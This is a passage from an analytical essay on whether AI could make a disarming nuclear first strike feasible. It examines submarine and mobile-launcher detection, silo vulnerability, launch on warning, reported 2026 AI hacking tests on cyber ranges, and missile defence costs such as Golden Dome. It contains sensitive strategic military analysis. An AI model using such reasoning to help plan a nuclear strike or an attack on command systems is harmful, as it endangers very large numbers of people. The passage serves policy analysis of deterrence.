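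AI could help find submarines by learning to separate their sound from background noise. But setting a detector to miss fewer submarines also makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a network checks 10 million patches of ocean every hour and wrongly reports a submarine in only one of every million empty patches. It would produce about 240 false alarms a day, in an ocean with perhaps ten real submarines. Better software can improve this trade-off, but it can't recover a signal that noise has completely masked.

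Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar would improve detection. He calls the improvement evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Some Chinese engineers are more optimistic about AI's use in finding submarines. A study by a Chinese helicopter institute found that an AI system for hunting submarines could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5%, the South China Morning Post reports. According to DW, the aim is a network that learns to recognise new evasion tactics. Even if the figure is right, there would be a 40% chance that at least one of ten hunted submarines would escape. The figure also seems to describe a hunt for a submarine in battle, which is easier than locating a whole fleet spread across an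 ocean.

### Wakes, lasers and magnetic fields

Satellite radar can't detect a submarine deep underwater, but it might detect its wake. A moving hull stirs together layers of water at different temperatures, which can slightly change the waves at the surface. Synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image, can capture those waves at night and through cloud.

American and Soviet scientists began working in the 1970s on using radar to detect submarines by their wakes. A Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes found that radar could pick out a wake in the right conditions, but that the chance of detection fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and at depth, and Stefanick finds no evidence that satellite radar could detect them reliably without many false alarms.

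Pimpale is more hopeful, because much of the remaining work is signal processing, which AI could do quickly. He thinks the method threatens Russia and China more than the United States, since submarines in shallow bastions have to stay closer to the surface. But those waters are also full of ordinary ships, which leave wakes too.

Lidar shines a laser into the sea and times the reflections. Pimpale gives a depth limit of about 200 metres and reports that China is working towards 500. That would be a much bigger step than the two figures suggest. In very clear water, where the light might halve every 20 metres, a pulse that travels down 200 metres and back keeps about a millionth of its strength. A pulse that travels down 500 metres and back would be a billion times weaker than that.

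The laser would also need a lot of power. Stefanick calculates that a satellite moving at 7 km a second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine's hull three times as it passed over. At one joule a pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser. For comparison, the least powerful laser weapons are around 10 kilowatts.

Clouds block the laser too. Pimpale points out that an attacker could choose a clear day, but the submarines would be in different places. If five patrol areas each had clear skies half the time, independently, all five would be clear on about 11 days a year. If each were clear a fifth of the time, the attacker would wait nearly nine years on average for one such day. Cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50% to nearly 80%, so both cases are plausible, although weather in neighbouring seas isn't really independent. Neither lasers nor satellite radar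 can find submarines under sea ice, where Russian and sometimes American boats operate.

A submarine's steel hull also distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Stefanick puts the usual detection range at about 1 km, and some people claim up to 6 km for new quantum sensors. Because the distortion weakens with the cube of distance, extending the range from 1 km to 6 km would require a sensor 216 times as sensitive, and extending it from 6 km to 60 km would require a further thousandfold increase in sensitivity.

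Pimpale's most speculative idea is to detect neutrinos, particles that stream out of a submarine's reactor and pass through almost anything. He is encouraged by a recent experiment that detected reactor neutrinos with a target of only 3 kg. But that detector was about 20 metres from the core of a commercial power reactor. At 20 km, the stream would be a million times weaker, and a submarine's much smaller reactor would emit fewer neutrinos to begin with.

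### Combining weak signals

The more serious argument for AI is that it could produce good tracking data by combining readings from several poor sensors. Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this was one plausible way AI might help track submarines, by merging sonar, magnetic and radar data with intercepted communications and reports from spies.

Suppose a patch of ocean has a 1-in-100,000 chance of containing a submarine. Three sensors each react to half of the submarines they pass over, but to only one in 200 empty patches. If one sensor reacts, the chance that a submarine is there rises to 1 in 1,000. If all three react, it rises to about 91%.

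That's a large gain from three sensors that are nearly useless separately, and it requires no new physics. But it works only if the sensors' errors are independent, and a good decoy might set off all three. Only one submarine in eight would set off all three sensors, so the searcher would have to keep looking.

The sensor data also has to reach a computer. A system that merges raw recordings can find fainter signals than one that merges each sensor's own list of detections, but it has to send far more data, often from underwater. An enemy can jam the links or cut the cables. An AI system would also need examples of how a rival's submarines appear to each sensor, and the rival has a strong incentive to keep those examples scarce.

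### Underwater drones

Navies have few attack submarines, the crewed boats that hunt other submarines, and each costs billions of dollars. Cheap underwater drones could in principle do some of their work. Pimpale thinks AI could let the drones operate independently for long periods, but they would also need enough energy to do so. A Chinese naval academy estimated that a large drone with an advanced fuel system could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km an hour, or about 12 days' travel. A missile submarine's patrol can last more than two months.

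One drone would therefore have to hand over to another, wherever the submarine was. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal to each other over 10 km, which he considers generous. Covering 10 million square kilometres would then take about 100,000 drones, plus others in transit or under repair.

Stefanick calls this impractical. But if AI cut the cost of each drone to $1 million, a fleet of 100,000 would cost $100 billion, about a tenth of what the United States spends on its military in a year. A country might pay that to disarm its main rival.

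Stealth is a bigger problem than cost. A signal loud enough to carry 10 km would probably reveal the drone to the submarine. Quieter signals that carried only 5 km would raise the number of drones needed to 400,000. Pimpale suggests giving drones small nuclear reactors so they could follow a submarine for longer. Stefanick replies that such a drone would need so much quieting that its size and cost would approach those of a crewed attack submarine.

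### From finding to tracking

Finding a submarine does little for an attacker who can't track it until the attack. A submarine that moves at speed v for a time t after a detection could be anywhere in a circle of area π(vt)². At 5 knots (5 nautical miles an hour), the circle covers about 79 square nautical miles after one hour and about 45,000 after a day, which is larger than England.

The area where a submarine could be grows with the square of the time since it was last located, so it soon grows faster than anyone can search it. Stefanick describes an attack submarine that travels at 10 km an hour and detects everything within 10 km on either side, so it searches 200 square kilometres an hour. If the submarine it is looking for moves at 5 knots, the area to search is growing faster than that after about 22 minutes.

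Starting without any detection is much slower. If a searcher with sweep width w moves at speed v through an area A, the chance of finding a randomly moving submarine within time t is

P = 1 − e^(−wvt/A)

Stefanick applies this to five missile submarines in a Russian or Chinese bastion. He assumes that each stays within its own area of 600,000 square kilometres, and that the United States knows the boundaries and sends two attack submarines into each. He also assumes no false alarms and no interference from the defenders. Even so, it takes about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any particular submarine, and the chance of having found all five by then is only about 77%.

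Ten attack submarines searching 10 million square kilometres of open ocean would need about 20 months for the same 95% chance. American submarines are also quieter, so the real detection range would be shorter. If AI doubled the detection range, the search times would halve, which would be useful but far from enough.

The surest way to keep track of a submarine is to follow it from port. But passive sonar gives the direction of a sound and not its distance, so a follower using it has to manoeuvre to work out where the target is. Following is hard to keep up unless the follower is faster and quieter than the target. The target can also lead the follower past sensors belonging to its own side, a tactic Cold War analysts called "delousing".

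The defenders would also be searching for the attack submarine. If their daily chance of detecting it were four times its chance of detecting the missile submarine, they would have an 80% chance of making the first detection. Defenders can raise those odds by adding sensors near their own coasts. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says China is building a sensor network that its leaders call an "Undersea Great Wall". He doubts that new sonar alone will make the oceans transparent.

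An attacker can wait for a good moment to strike. If a navy could track each of ten submarines 90% of the time, independently, it would be tracking all ten at once about 35% of the time. But it would still have to know that all ten tracks were real. A series of false alarms can look convincingly like the track of a submarine that doesn't exist, and a tracking system can switch from a real submarine to a decoy without anyone noticing.

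### The Cold War record

The US Navy's success in tracking Soviet submarines began in the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. In the 1960s and 1970s, Soviet missiles had short ranges, so many submarines had to pass through these waters to get within reach of American targets. The navy put listening arrays on the seabed there, then sent aircraft and submarines to locate each contact more precisely.

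Longer-range missiles later let the Soviet submarines stay in bastions. The Americans followed them there with attack submarines, listened with arrays towed behind ships, and tapped Soviet undersea communications cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told interviewers that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Cote (2019) concludes that the ocean hid American missile submarines well during the Cold War, but not Soviet ones.

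Jeremiah's statement is one officer's recollection of secret operations, and nobody tested whether the navy could have destroyed the whole fleet. The number of American attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific has also shrunk, from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022, and Russian boats have become much quieter. China's are probably noisier than Russia's, but in 2018 a retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress that they weren't loud enough to find "with high certainty" when a crisis began.

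A great power's submarines can be exposed to detection for years without its government understanding how badly. The Soviet Union reportedly learned how exposed its submarines were partly from John Walker, an American naval communications specialist who spied for it until 1985.

### If sensing research sped up tenfold

*The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that technology is making every kind of nuclear force harder to protect. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warns that new sensors and data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unable to guarantee retaliation. In 2020, researchers at the Australian National University asked whether the oceans would become transparent over the next 30 years (ANU School of Cybernetics, *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, 2020).

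Stefanick disagrees, and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond. But all these forecasts are based on roughly the normal pace of research. If AI made sensing research ten times faster, as in OpenAI's thought experiment about the Columbia-class submarine, 20 years of progress would take two years.

New submarines can't be built as quickly as AI could improve the sensors used to find them. The US Navy plans to keep each Columbia-class boat for about 42 years. If AI made researchers ten times faster, they would make 42 years of progress on sensors in just over four. Pimpale thinks a new submarine would take at least five to seven years even if AI did most of the design. By then it would face sensors that planners had expected 50 to 70 years after work on it began. He estimates that a country with a large enough lead in AI could build a surveillance network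 in two to four years, which could leave its rival exposed for a time.

More research doesn't always bring better detection, though. Scientists have studied submarine wakes for about fifty years without publishing a reliable way to track a slow, deep boat from space. If they had worked ten times faster, they might have reached the same result in five years. Experiments at sea and sensor manufacturing also take time, and Pimpale has the same doubts about making sensors as about making interceptors.

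A navy can also respond without building new submarines, by changing patrol routes, improving the software on existing boats, or adding decoys. These responses needn't match every advance in sensing, as long as they keep the attacker unsure where a few of the boats are.

A tenfold speed-up would make the sceptics' dates unreliable, but most of their physical arguments would still hold. A surprise is most likely to come from combining weak signals, because that depends more on software than on new sensors. But the attacker would still need to track nearly every submarine at sea continuously for long periods. This would be easier for the United States than for China, because it would have fewer submarines to track. China has six missile submarines and the United States has fourteen, according to General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command.

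### Mobile launchers on land

A mobile launcher is much easier to see than a submarine because it is a very large lorry, usually on or near a road, and a satellite can photograph it. The difficulty is seeing it often enough and recognising it among other vehicles.

Pimpale says that radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every 30 minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 40 km an hour could travel 20 km, or move between shelters without appearing in an image. With a pass every minute, it could travel less than 700 metres, and hiding between passes would become impractical.

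The United States is developing satellites to track moving vehicles continuously, with the first launches due in 2028, and Pimpale expects China to have a similar system around the same time. Neither country needs a breakthrough in AI for this. But radar satellites look sideways, so mountains can hide a road from them, and Russia and China deliberately route many of their patrols through mountains. Ordinary cameras can look straight down into valleys, but only in daylight and clear weather.

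AI would be most useful for going through the images. Winter-Levy notes that states already collect more data than their analysts can study, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training a recognition system.

Even an accurate recognition system would still produce many false alarms, because launchers are rare. Suppose 100 launchers are on the road among 100,000 heavy lorries. A system that recognises 99% of launchers and mistakes only one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 99 launchers and about 100 lorries. Continuous coverage could solve much of this problem, because a satellite network could follow each launcher from its garrison and would have to identify it only once. But the network would lose track of a launcher that entered a tunnel with several exits.

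A tunnel can be as simple as metal mesh over a road, which blocks radar if the holes are small enough, with opaque fabric on top to block cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could cover a few hundred miles of remote road this way within months. He suggests satellites might then detect exhaust gases leaking through the mesh, but the defender could seal and ventilate the tunnels at greater expense. Eventually the launchers would be confined to a costly network of fixed shelters, much like those the United States considered for its missiles in the 1980s and abandoned.

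Decoys are another cheap way to protect mobile launchers. If a country built nine convincing decoys for every launcher, an attacker that couldn't tell them apart would have to strike ten times as many vehicles. Geist's doubts about whether computers can solve such a search problem apply here too. However, a decoy that stays in one place or never visits a garrison may be easy to spot.

Past hunts for mobile missiles have gone badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition sent hundreds of sorties against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, an effort Breaking Defense calls "largely fruitless". The US Air Force's survey found no indisputable proof that its aircraft had destroyed any mobile launchers. According to the survey, some of the targets they hit were probably decoys or ordinary lorries. The coalition controlled the air over an open desert, which should have made the hunt easier, but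 its sensors were far worse than today's.

A more recent test is Russia's hunt for Ukraine's American-made HIMARS rocket launchers. Russia began hunting them with drones and satellites in the summer of 2022, but the first visually confirmed loss came only in March 2024. HIMARS are smaller than nuclear missile launchers, and Russia has fewer satellites than the United States. Still, the case suggests that drones and satellites don't make moving vehicles easy to destroy.

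### In garrison or on the road

All this matters only once the launchers have left their garrisons, where most of them stay in peacetime. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind. A country attacked this way would have to rely on its submarines at sea and on launching its other missiles before they were destroyed.

Peacetime is also when a government has the least reason to start a nuclear war. In a crisis, when a government is more likely to consider an attack, the other side's launchers would probably disperse and more of its submarines would go to sea. The attacker would then have much poorer information about their locations.

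Dispersing mobile missile launchers can make a crisis worse, because a rival may think they are leaving their garrisons to prepare for an attack. If the rival thinks it can find them now but not in six hours, it also has a reason to strike quickly. A country that lost confidence in its submarines might avoid this by keeping launchers on the road all the time, but they would have more accidents and wear out faster.

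FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that by 2020 the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on finding mobile missiles, and it predicts more dangerous crises and larger arsenals as a result. Better tracking could have these effects even if it never made a disarming strike possible.

### Silos and accurate missiles

Silos can't be hidden, so thick concrete and steel protect them. Lieber and Press argue that better accuracy has undermined this protection. The distance at which an explosion can destroy a silo grows with the cube root of the explosion's power, so a warhead that lands half as far from the silo can do the same damage with an eighth of the power.

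"The New Era of Counterforce" estimates that an American land-based missile had about a 54% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and a 74% chance in 2017. For submarine-launched missiles, the chance rose from 9% to 80%. The submarine improvement matters more because it made hundreds of additional warheads effective against silos.

If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of China's 320 new silos, and each warhead had an independent 80% chance of success, about 13 silos would survive. If each warhead had a 9% chance, as in 1985, about 265 would survive. The attack would use 640 warheads, more than a third of those the United States has deployed, and some might hit empty silos.

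Accuracy also affects how many people an attack would kill. To destroy a silo with a less accurate missile, an attacker has to use a powerful warhead that explodes at ground level and throws up radioactive dust. A 1986 study that Pimpale cites estimated that such an attack on American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people through blast and fire, and 2.2 to 14.9 million through fallout. Lieber and Press think highly accurate missiles with smaller warheads could produce almost no fallout.

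Pimpale expects AI to improve missile accuracy further, since much of the work involves software and signal processing. But a military would have to test a much more accurate long-range missile in flight, and other countries watch such tests closely.

Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues responded to Lieber and Press's article in *New Era or New Error?* (2018), and later work has challenged the article's claims about submarines. Pimpale, who shares many of Lieber and Press's concerns, says they don't examine submarine detection technologies in depth. Sanchez does, and finds little evidence that submarines are becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press's argument about accuracy is stronger than their argument about hidden forces, because greater accuracy helps a missile hit a fixed silo but doesn't help locate a submarine.

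A country that fears for its silos can still fall back on launch on warning, because even an accurate strike is useless against a silo that has already fired its missile.

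## Whether retaliation could be prevented or intercepted

A government that plans to fire its silo-based missiles before an attack destroys them has only minutes to detect the attack, decide that it is real and get an order to its crews. An attacker might try to disrupt that process. It might also try to shoot down any missiles that are launched. In Pimpale's scenario, missile defence has to make up for failures in the rest of the first strike.

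### Minutes to decide

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the warheads later, once they rise above the horizon, and provide an independent check. The United States, Russia and China all have both kinds of sensor. Officers judge whether the attack looks real and brief the country's leader. If the leader decides to retaliate, the order goes to the missile crews, who confirm it is genuine and fire.

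A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A missile from a submarine near the coast can arrive in ten minutes or less. Lieber and Press once estimated that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to process a warning and decide how to respond. If these figures are right, they could respond to a land-based attack before it arrived, but not to one from nearby submarines.

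Leaders also have good reason not to hurry, because warnings of an attack can be false. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he was told in a second call that it was a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for an American launch.

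Perhaps for this reason, governments have left open whether they would fire on warning alone. In a 1981 directive, the Reagan administration chose not to rely on doing so, but wanted Soviet planners to remain unsure whether it would. In 1997 an American official described the policy as waiting for actual nuclear explosions before retaliating. Russia's 2024 policy allows a nuclear response to reliable information that a massive attack is crossing its border, and a Chinese military document also accepts firing before enemy warheads land. Pimpale suspects that all three countries would in practice wait for at least one explosion, but an attacker relying on that guess would risk retaliation against its own cities if it were wrong.

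### Why doubt could work either way

If leaders stop trusting their warning and command systems, they might become more cautious or quicker to fire. Let p be the chance that a warning is real, L the loss from waiting if it is real, and W the loss from firing if it isn't. Firing at once is the better choice only if

p > W / (W + L)

If starting a nuclear war by mistake is ten times as bad as losing the silos, W is 10 and L is 1, so the leader should be at least 91% sure before firing. A leader who suspects that someone has tampered with the sensors will put p lower and is more likely to wait. But a leader who suspects that communications are about to fail may think a later order won't get through, which raises L. If L rises to 5, the leader needs to be only 67% sure.

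The same news of a break-in could have both effects, and the leader may not know which part of the system was breached. L stays small when a government trusts its submarines to survive, so better submarine detection would also make hacking more dangerous.

An attacker who tries to slow down retaliation could provoke it. Pimpale accepts that a country that noticed somebody probing its command system might raise its alert level, sending out the submarines and mobile launchers that the attacker most needs to catch at their bases. The country might also give commanders advance authority to fire, or set up some form of automated retaliation.

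### What the 2026 hacking tests show

AI models became much better at hacking during 2026. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended test network that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

On 1 December the institute published results for Zero Energy, a much harder network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers deliberately left no way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. Both Astra models did original security research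 during the tests, which the institute hadn't seen before.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the computers had automated protection, but no human or AI team responded to intrusions, one important Windows protection was switched off, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally stop these models from helping with attacks. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*), because the models might do better with larger budgets or human help.

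Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). Harder tests support this caution. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests of attacks against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

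Nuclear command systems have important protections that Zero Energy lacked. Governments isolate them from the internet, build in several independent channels, and have people monitor them. AISI's models began with a connection to the network they were attacking, which isolation is meant to deny an intruder. No public test has involved a real nuclear command system, so the results can't show whether one is vulnerable.

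Cyberattacks can reach computers that are not connected to the internet. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant whose control computers were isolated in this way. But Stuxnet had months to work, and breaking only some of the centrifuges was still useful. An attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation would have to block every channel that could carry a launch order, and do so at a particular moment.

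Even a perfect test score is weak evidence of that kind of reliability. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12. A 78% success rate is far too low for a government about to start a nuclear war, even though it would be excellent for a criminal, who can try another company after a failure.

The tests are better evidence that AI could make leaders doubt their command systems. This month the US National Security Agency described AI companies' discoveries, along with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information (CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*). Leaders who hear such warnings may trust their command systems less even if nobody has tampered with them. They can also use the same models to look for weaknesses in their own systems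 and fix them, which is probably the models' best use for nuclear stability.

### The interceptors in service today

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to stop any missiles that do launch. They are designed to hit warheads in space during the middle phase of flight, which can last about 20 minutes. Pimpale gives each interceptor a 55% chance of success. Between 1999 and 2023, the system hit its target in a little over half of about twenty intercept tests. The crews in those tests generally knew roughly when a target was coming.

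Suppose the crews fire four interceptors at each warhead. They can then engage 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping each one is

1 − 0.45⁴ ≈ 96%

President Trump's 2017 claim of 97% came from this sort of arithmetic. The 96% figure is the chance of stopping each warhead, so the chance of stopping all 11 is only about 63%, and no interceptors would be left for a twelfth. A single surviving submarine could carry dozens of warheads. If the crews instead fired one interceptor at each of 44 warheads, about 20 would get through.

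The 55% is also uncertain. A system with a true success rate of 40% would have about a one in eight chance of doing at least this well in twenty tests. At that 40% rate, four shots at a warhead would stop it 87% of the time.

Decoys would make interception harder. In space, no air slows a light balloon, so it travels alongside the warheads and can look like a warhead to a sensor. If each warhead had three decoys that the defenders couldn't tell apart from it, the same 44 interceptors would cover about three warheads instead of 11. Pimpale suggests using lasers in orbit to tell them apart, since a brief pulse would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a warhead.

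Russia's missile defence system protects only Moscow, and China has no known nationwide system. So today neither the United States nor its rivals could stop a serious retaliation.

Pimpale thinks AI could help cut the price of an American interceptor from $70 million to about $3 million. But each interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI wouldn't make much cheaper. Firing four interceptors at each of 100 warheads would take 400 interceptors. With their silos, these would cost about $36 billion at today's prices, and about $10 billion if the price of an interceptor fell to $3 million. Putting several interceptors in each silo, as Pimpale proposes, would save more.

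### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, meant to stop every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The project, now named Golden Dome, revives the 1980s idea of putting interceptors in orbit, where they could hit missiles while the missiles' engines are still burning and before they release warheads and decoys.

Its first stage is much more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, plans by 2028 to connect systems that the military mostly already owns. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that the aim is to deter a limited attack by a "rogue nation" or a "decapitation" strike (a surprise attack on the country's leaders). A second stage would add newer technology by 2035.

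Protecting the leadership could make a crisis safer, because leaders who expect to survive have less reason to fire quickly. A rival might instead see it as preparation for absorbing whatever retaliation was left after an American first strike, since both purposes would require much the same equipment.

Guetlein puts the cost at about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates costs for the US Congress, put it at $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fulfills the president's order. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has given a range of $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

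These estimates don't really cover the same system. The Pentagon has published few details of its design, so CBO had to devise one from the order. Guetlein complains that outsiders estimate the cost by multiplying the price of an old system (NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026)). His own figure also warrants some scepticism, since he has told Congress that the space-based interceptors might be left out of the final design. Defense One (2026) reports that CBO's estimate drops to $448 billion without them.

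Even the full system in CBO's study would not be "an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack.

Progress on the interceptors has been mixed. The Space Force hired 12 companies in April 2026 to develop prototypes. By early December it had dropped SpaceX and two others from the group writing software to control the satellites, and Firefly Aerospace and Booz Allen Hamilton from the group working on how a satellite would launch its interceptor. Bloomberg's sources, cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Пентагон виключив SpaceX із проєкту розробки супутників-перехоплювачів системи ПРО "Золотий купол"*, attributed the cuts to poor results in the first round of tests. SpaceX is one of the companies whose low costs make Pimpale optimistic about space hardware, but cheap rockets evidently don't guarantee a good weapon. SpaceX failed one part of the contest and may still be able to build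 such weapons, and it still has other Golden Dome work.

The effort may also lack funding. In August, Guetlein warned that it would probably end without more money (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026)). The extra money the administration wants for 2027 depends on a separate bill that Congress hasn't passed.

### Why space-based interceptors are numerous and expensive

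A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half and is out of range of any particular launch site for nearly all of that time. A long-range missile's engines burn for only three to five minutes, and the defenders need part of that time to detect the launch and decide to fire.

A rough calculation shows what this does to the numbers. If an interceptor has 100 seconds to fly and travels at 5 km a second, it can reach 500 km. That gives it a circle of about 785,000 square kilometres, while the Earth's surface is 510 million. To have one interceptor in range of any given launch, on average, the defenders need

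510,000,000 / (π × 500²) ≈ 650 satellites

Stopping ten missiles fired together from one place takes ten times as many interceptors as stopping one, or 6,500. This estimate ignores the satellites' altitude and the way their orbits bunch together, but it is close to CBO's figure. The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* reports that CBO assumed 7,800 interceptors to engage ten missiles at once.

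The defenders also need many more interceptors if they have less time. With 50 seconds instead of 100, each interceptor reaches half as far and covers a quarter of the area, so the defenders need four times as many.

Low orbits add to the expense because the thin air there slows satellites down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, according to CBO, they could fall and burn up within about five years. Over 20 years, the country would have to buy the whole fleet about four times, or roughly 31,000 satellites in total.

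### Pimpale's 100,000 interceptors

Pimpale proposes a far larger but much cheaper fleet. He supposes that stopping one missile might take 10,000 interceptors, the number originally planned for Brilliant Pebbles, a similar American plan from the 1980s. A submarine can fire ten missiles in quick succession, so he supposes that stopping them all might take 100,000.

| | CBO | Pimpale |
|---|---|---|
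| Interceptors in orbit | 7,800 | 100,000 |
| Missiles they could engage together | 10 | 10 |
| Interceptors per missile | 780 | 10,000 |
| Cost | $743 billion over 20 years | About $20 billion to build and launch once |
| Cost per interceptor | About $24 million | About $200,000 |

His fleet is therefore probably larger than necessary. By CBO's ratio, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles at once. A submarine also fires only about one missile a minute, and a satellite moves about 450 km in that time, so a few more interceptors would come into range between launches. Defense One's estimate of tens or hundreds of thousands of satellites is for stopping any number of missiles from anywhere, which is much harder than intercepting the missiles that survive a first strike.

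The main disagreement is about price, with Pimpale's interceptors costing about 1/120 as much as CBO's. He assumes that launching a kilogram into orbit will cost $100, compared with about $1,600 today, and that a one-tonne interceptor will cost $100,000 to make. He starts from a 1988 forecast for a weapon that was never built, which is equivalent to about $0.9 million to $1.5 million per interceptor in today's money. At that price and today's launch costs, his fleet would cost about $250 billion to $300 billion instead of $20 billion.

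Cheaper launches won't close much of the gap with CBO's estimate. At $1,600 a kilogram, launching a one-tonne satellite costs $1.6 million, about 7% of the price per satellite that the estimate implies. This fits the conclusion of *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025). The interceptor itself has to become very cheap, so AI has to lower production costs as well as design costs.

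Replacing the satellites every five years would raise Pimpale's total to about $80 billion over two decades. If his price estimate is right, the United States could easily afford the system even with these replacements.

Suppose a rival adds one missile that costs $100 million. By CBO's estimates, the defenders would have to spend about $74 billion over 20 years to be able to stop it, a cost-exchange ratio of about 740. If CBO is right about how many satellites they need and Pimpale is right about what each one costs, they would spend about $620 million, and the ratio would be about 6.

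A first strike would lower this ratio for the attacker. If it destroyed 95% of the rival's missiles, the attacker would have to plan its defence against only one in every twenty the rival built. The ratio would fall from 740 to 37 on CBO's numbers, and from 6 to 0.3 on the more favourable ones. So Pimpale has good reason to treat defence against a weakened retaliation as a different problem from Golden Dome's. But a state that built its defence on this assumption could rely on it only if it struck first, and its rival could work that out too.

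### What 95% effective means

Suppose 100 warheads survive and a defence stops each one 95% of the time. On average five get through. The chance of stopping all of them is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If 100 warheads survive and the defence stops each one 95% of the time, even an attacker willing to lose two cities has only about a 12% chance that no more than two warheads get through. For a 90% chance of stopping all 100, the defence would have to stop each warhead 99.9% of the time. If only ten warheads survived, a 95% defence would have a 60% chance of stopping them all, so destroying more warheads before they are launched helps the attacker a great deal.

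These calculations assume that each interception succeeds or fails independently, but a single software flaw, broken radar link or convincing decoy can defeat every interceptor at once.

Firing several interceptors at one target helps less if a single problem can defeat them all. If each interceptor has a 55% chance of success and failures are independent, four shots stop a warhead 96% of the time. If there is a 20% chance of a problem that defeats every interceptor, and each one's overall success rate is still 55%, four shots stop the warhead about 79% of the time, and no number of extra shots can raise that above 80%.

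Shared failures change the odds of stopping a whole attack. Suppose a defence works perfectly on 19 days out of 20 and fails completely on the other. It stops 95% of warheads on average, as does a defence that has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. But against 100 warheads, the first defence has a 95% chance of stopping them all and a 5% chance of stopping none, while the second has a 0.6% chance of stopping them all. A leader can't tell from an average success rate, or from test flights against one or two targets, which kind of defence the country has.

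### How the requirements multiply

A disarming strike has to keep the rival from launching on warning, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, destroy its silos, and intercept any missiles it still launches. If all five tasks had to succeed completely, and each had an independent 90% chance, the strike would have a 59% chance of working. For a 90% chance overall, each task would need a chance of about 98%.

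Interceptors can stop some of the warheads that a first strike misses. A warhead lands only if it survives the strike and then gets past the defence. If 10% survive and 5% of those get past, each warhead has a 0.5% chance of landing. But the attacker has to stop hundreds of warheads, so some could still land.

An imaginary rival has 600 warheads: 300 in silos, 200 on mobile launchers and 100 divided between two submarines at sea. The attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each silo warhead and a 90% chance of destroying each mobile warhead and each submarine. On average, 45 warheads survive. The last column of the table adds a 20% chance that the rival fires all its silo warheads before the attack lands.

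| Defence stops each warhead | Average number landing | Chance that none lands | The same, with a 20% risk of launch on warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 2.3 | 14% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.5 | 65% | 53% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 96% | 91% |

These assumptions give the attacker extraordinary success by any historical standard, yet it still needs a nearly perfect defence. They also assume that the rival is caught off guard. If the rival had dispersed its mobile launchers and half of them survived, the 65% in the middle row would fall to 29%.

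A large lead in AI could improve all of these chances together, because better software would help with searching, aiming and interception. This is the best argument against simply multiplying five pessimistic guesses. But it also means that one mistaken belief about how good the software is could make all the estimates wrong. A leader who thought the top and bottom rows of the table equally likely, and who ignored launch on warning, would estimate about a 55% chance of escaping retaliation.

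## How the weaker side could restore the balance

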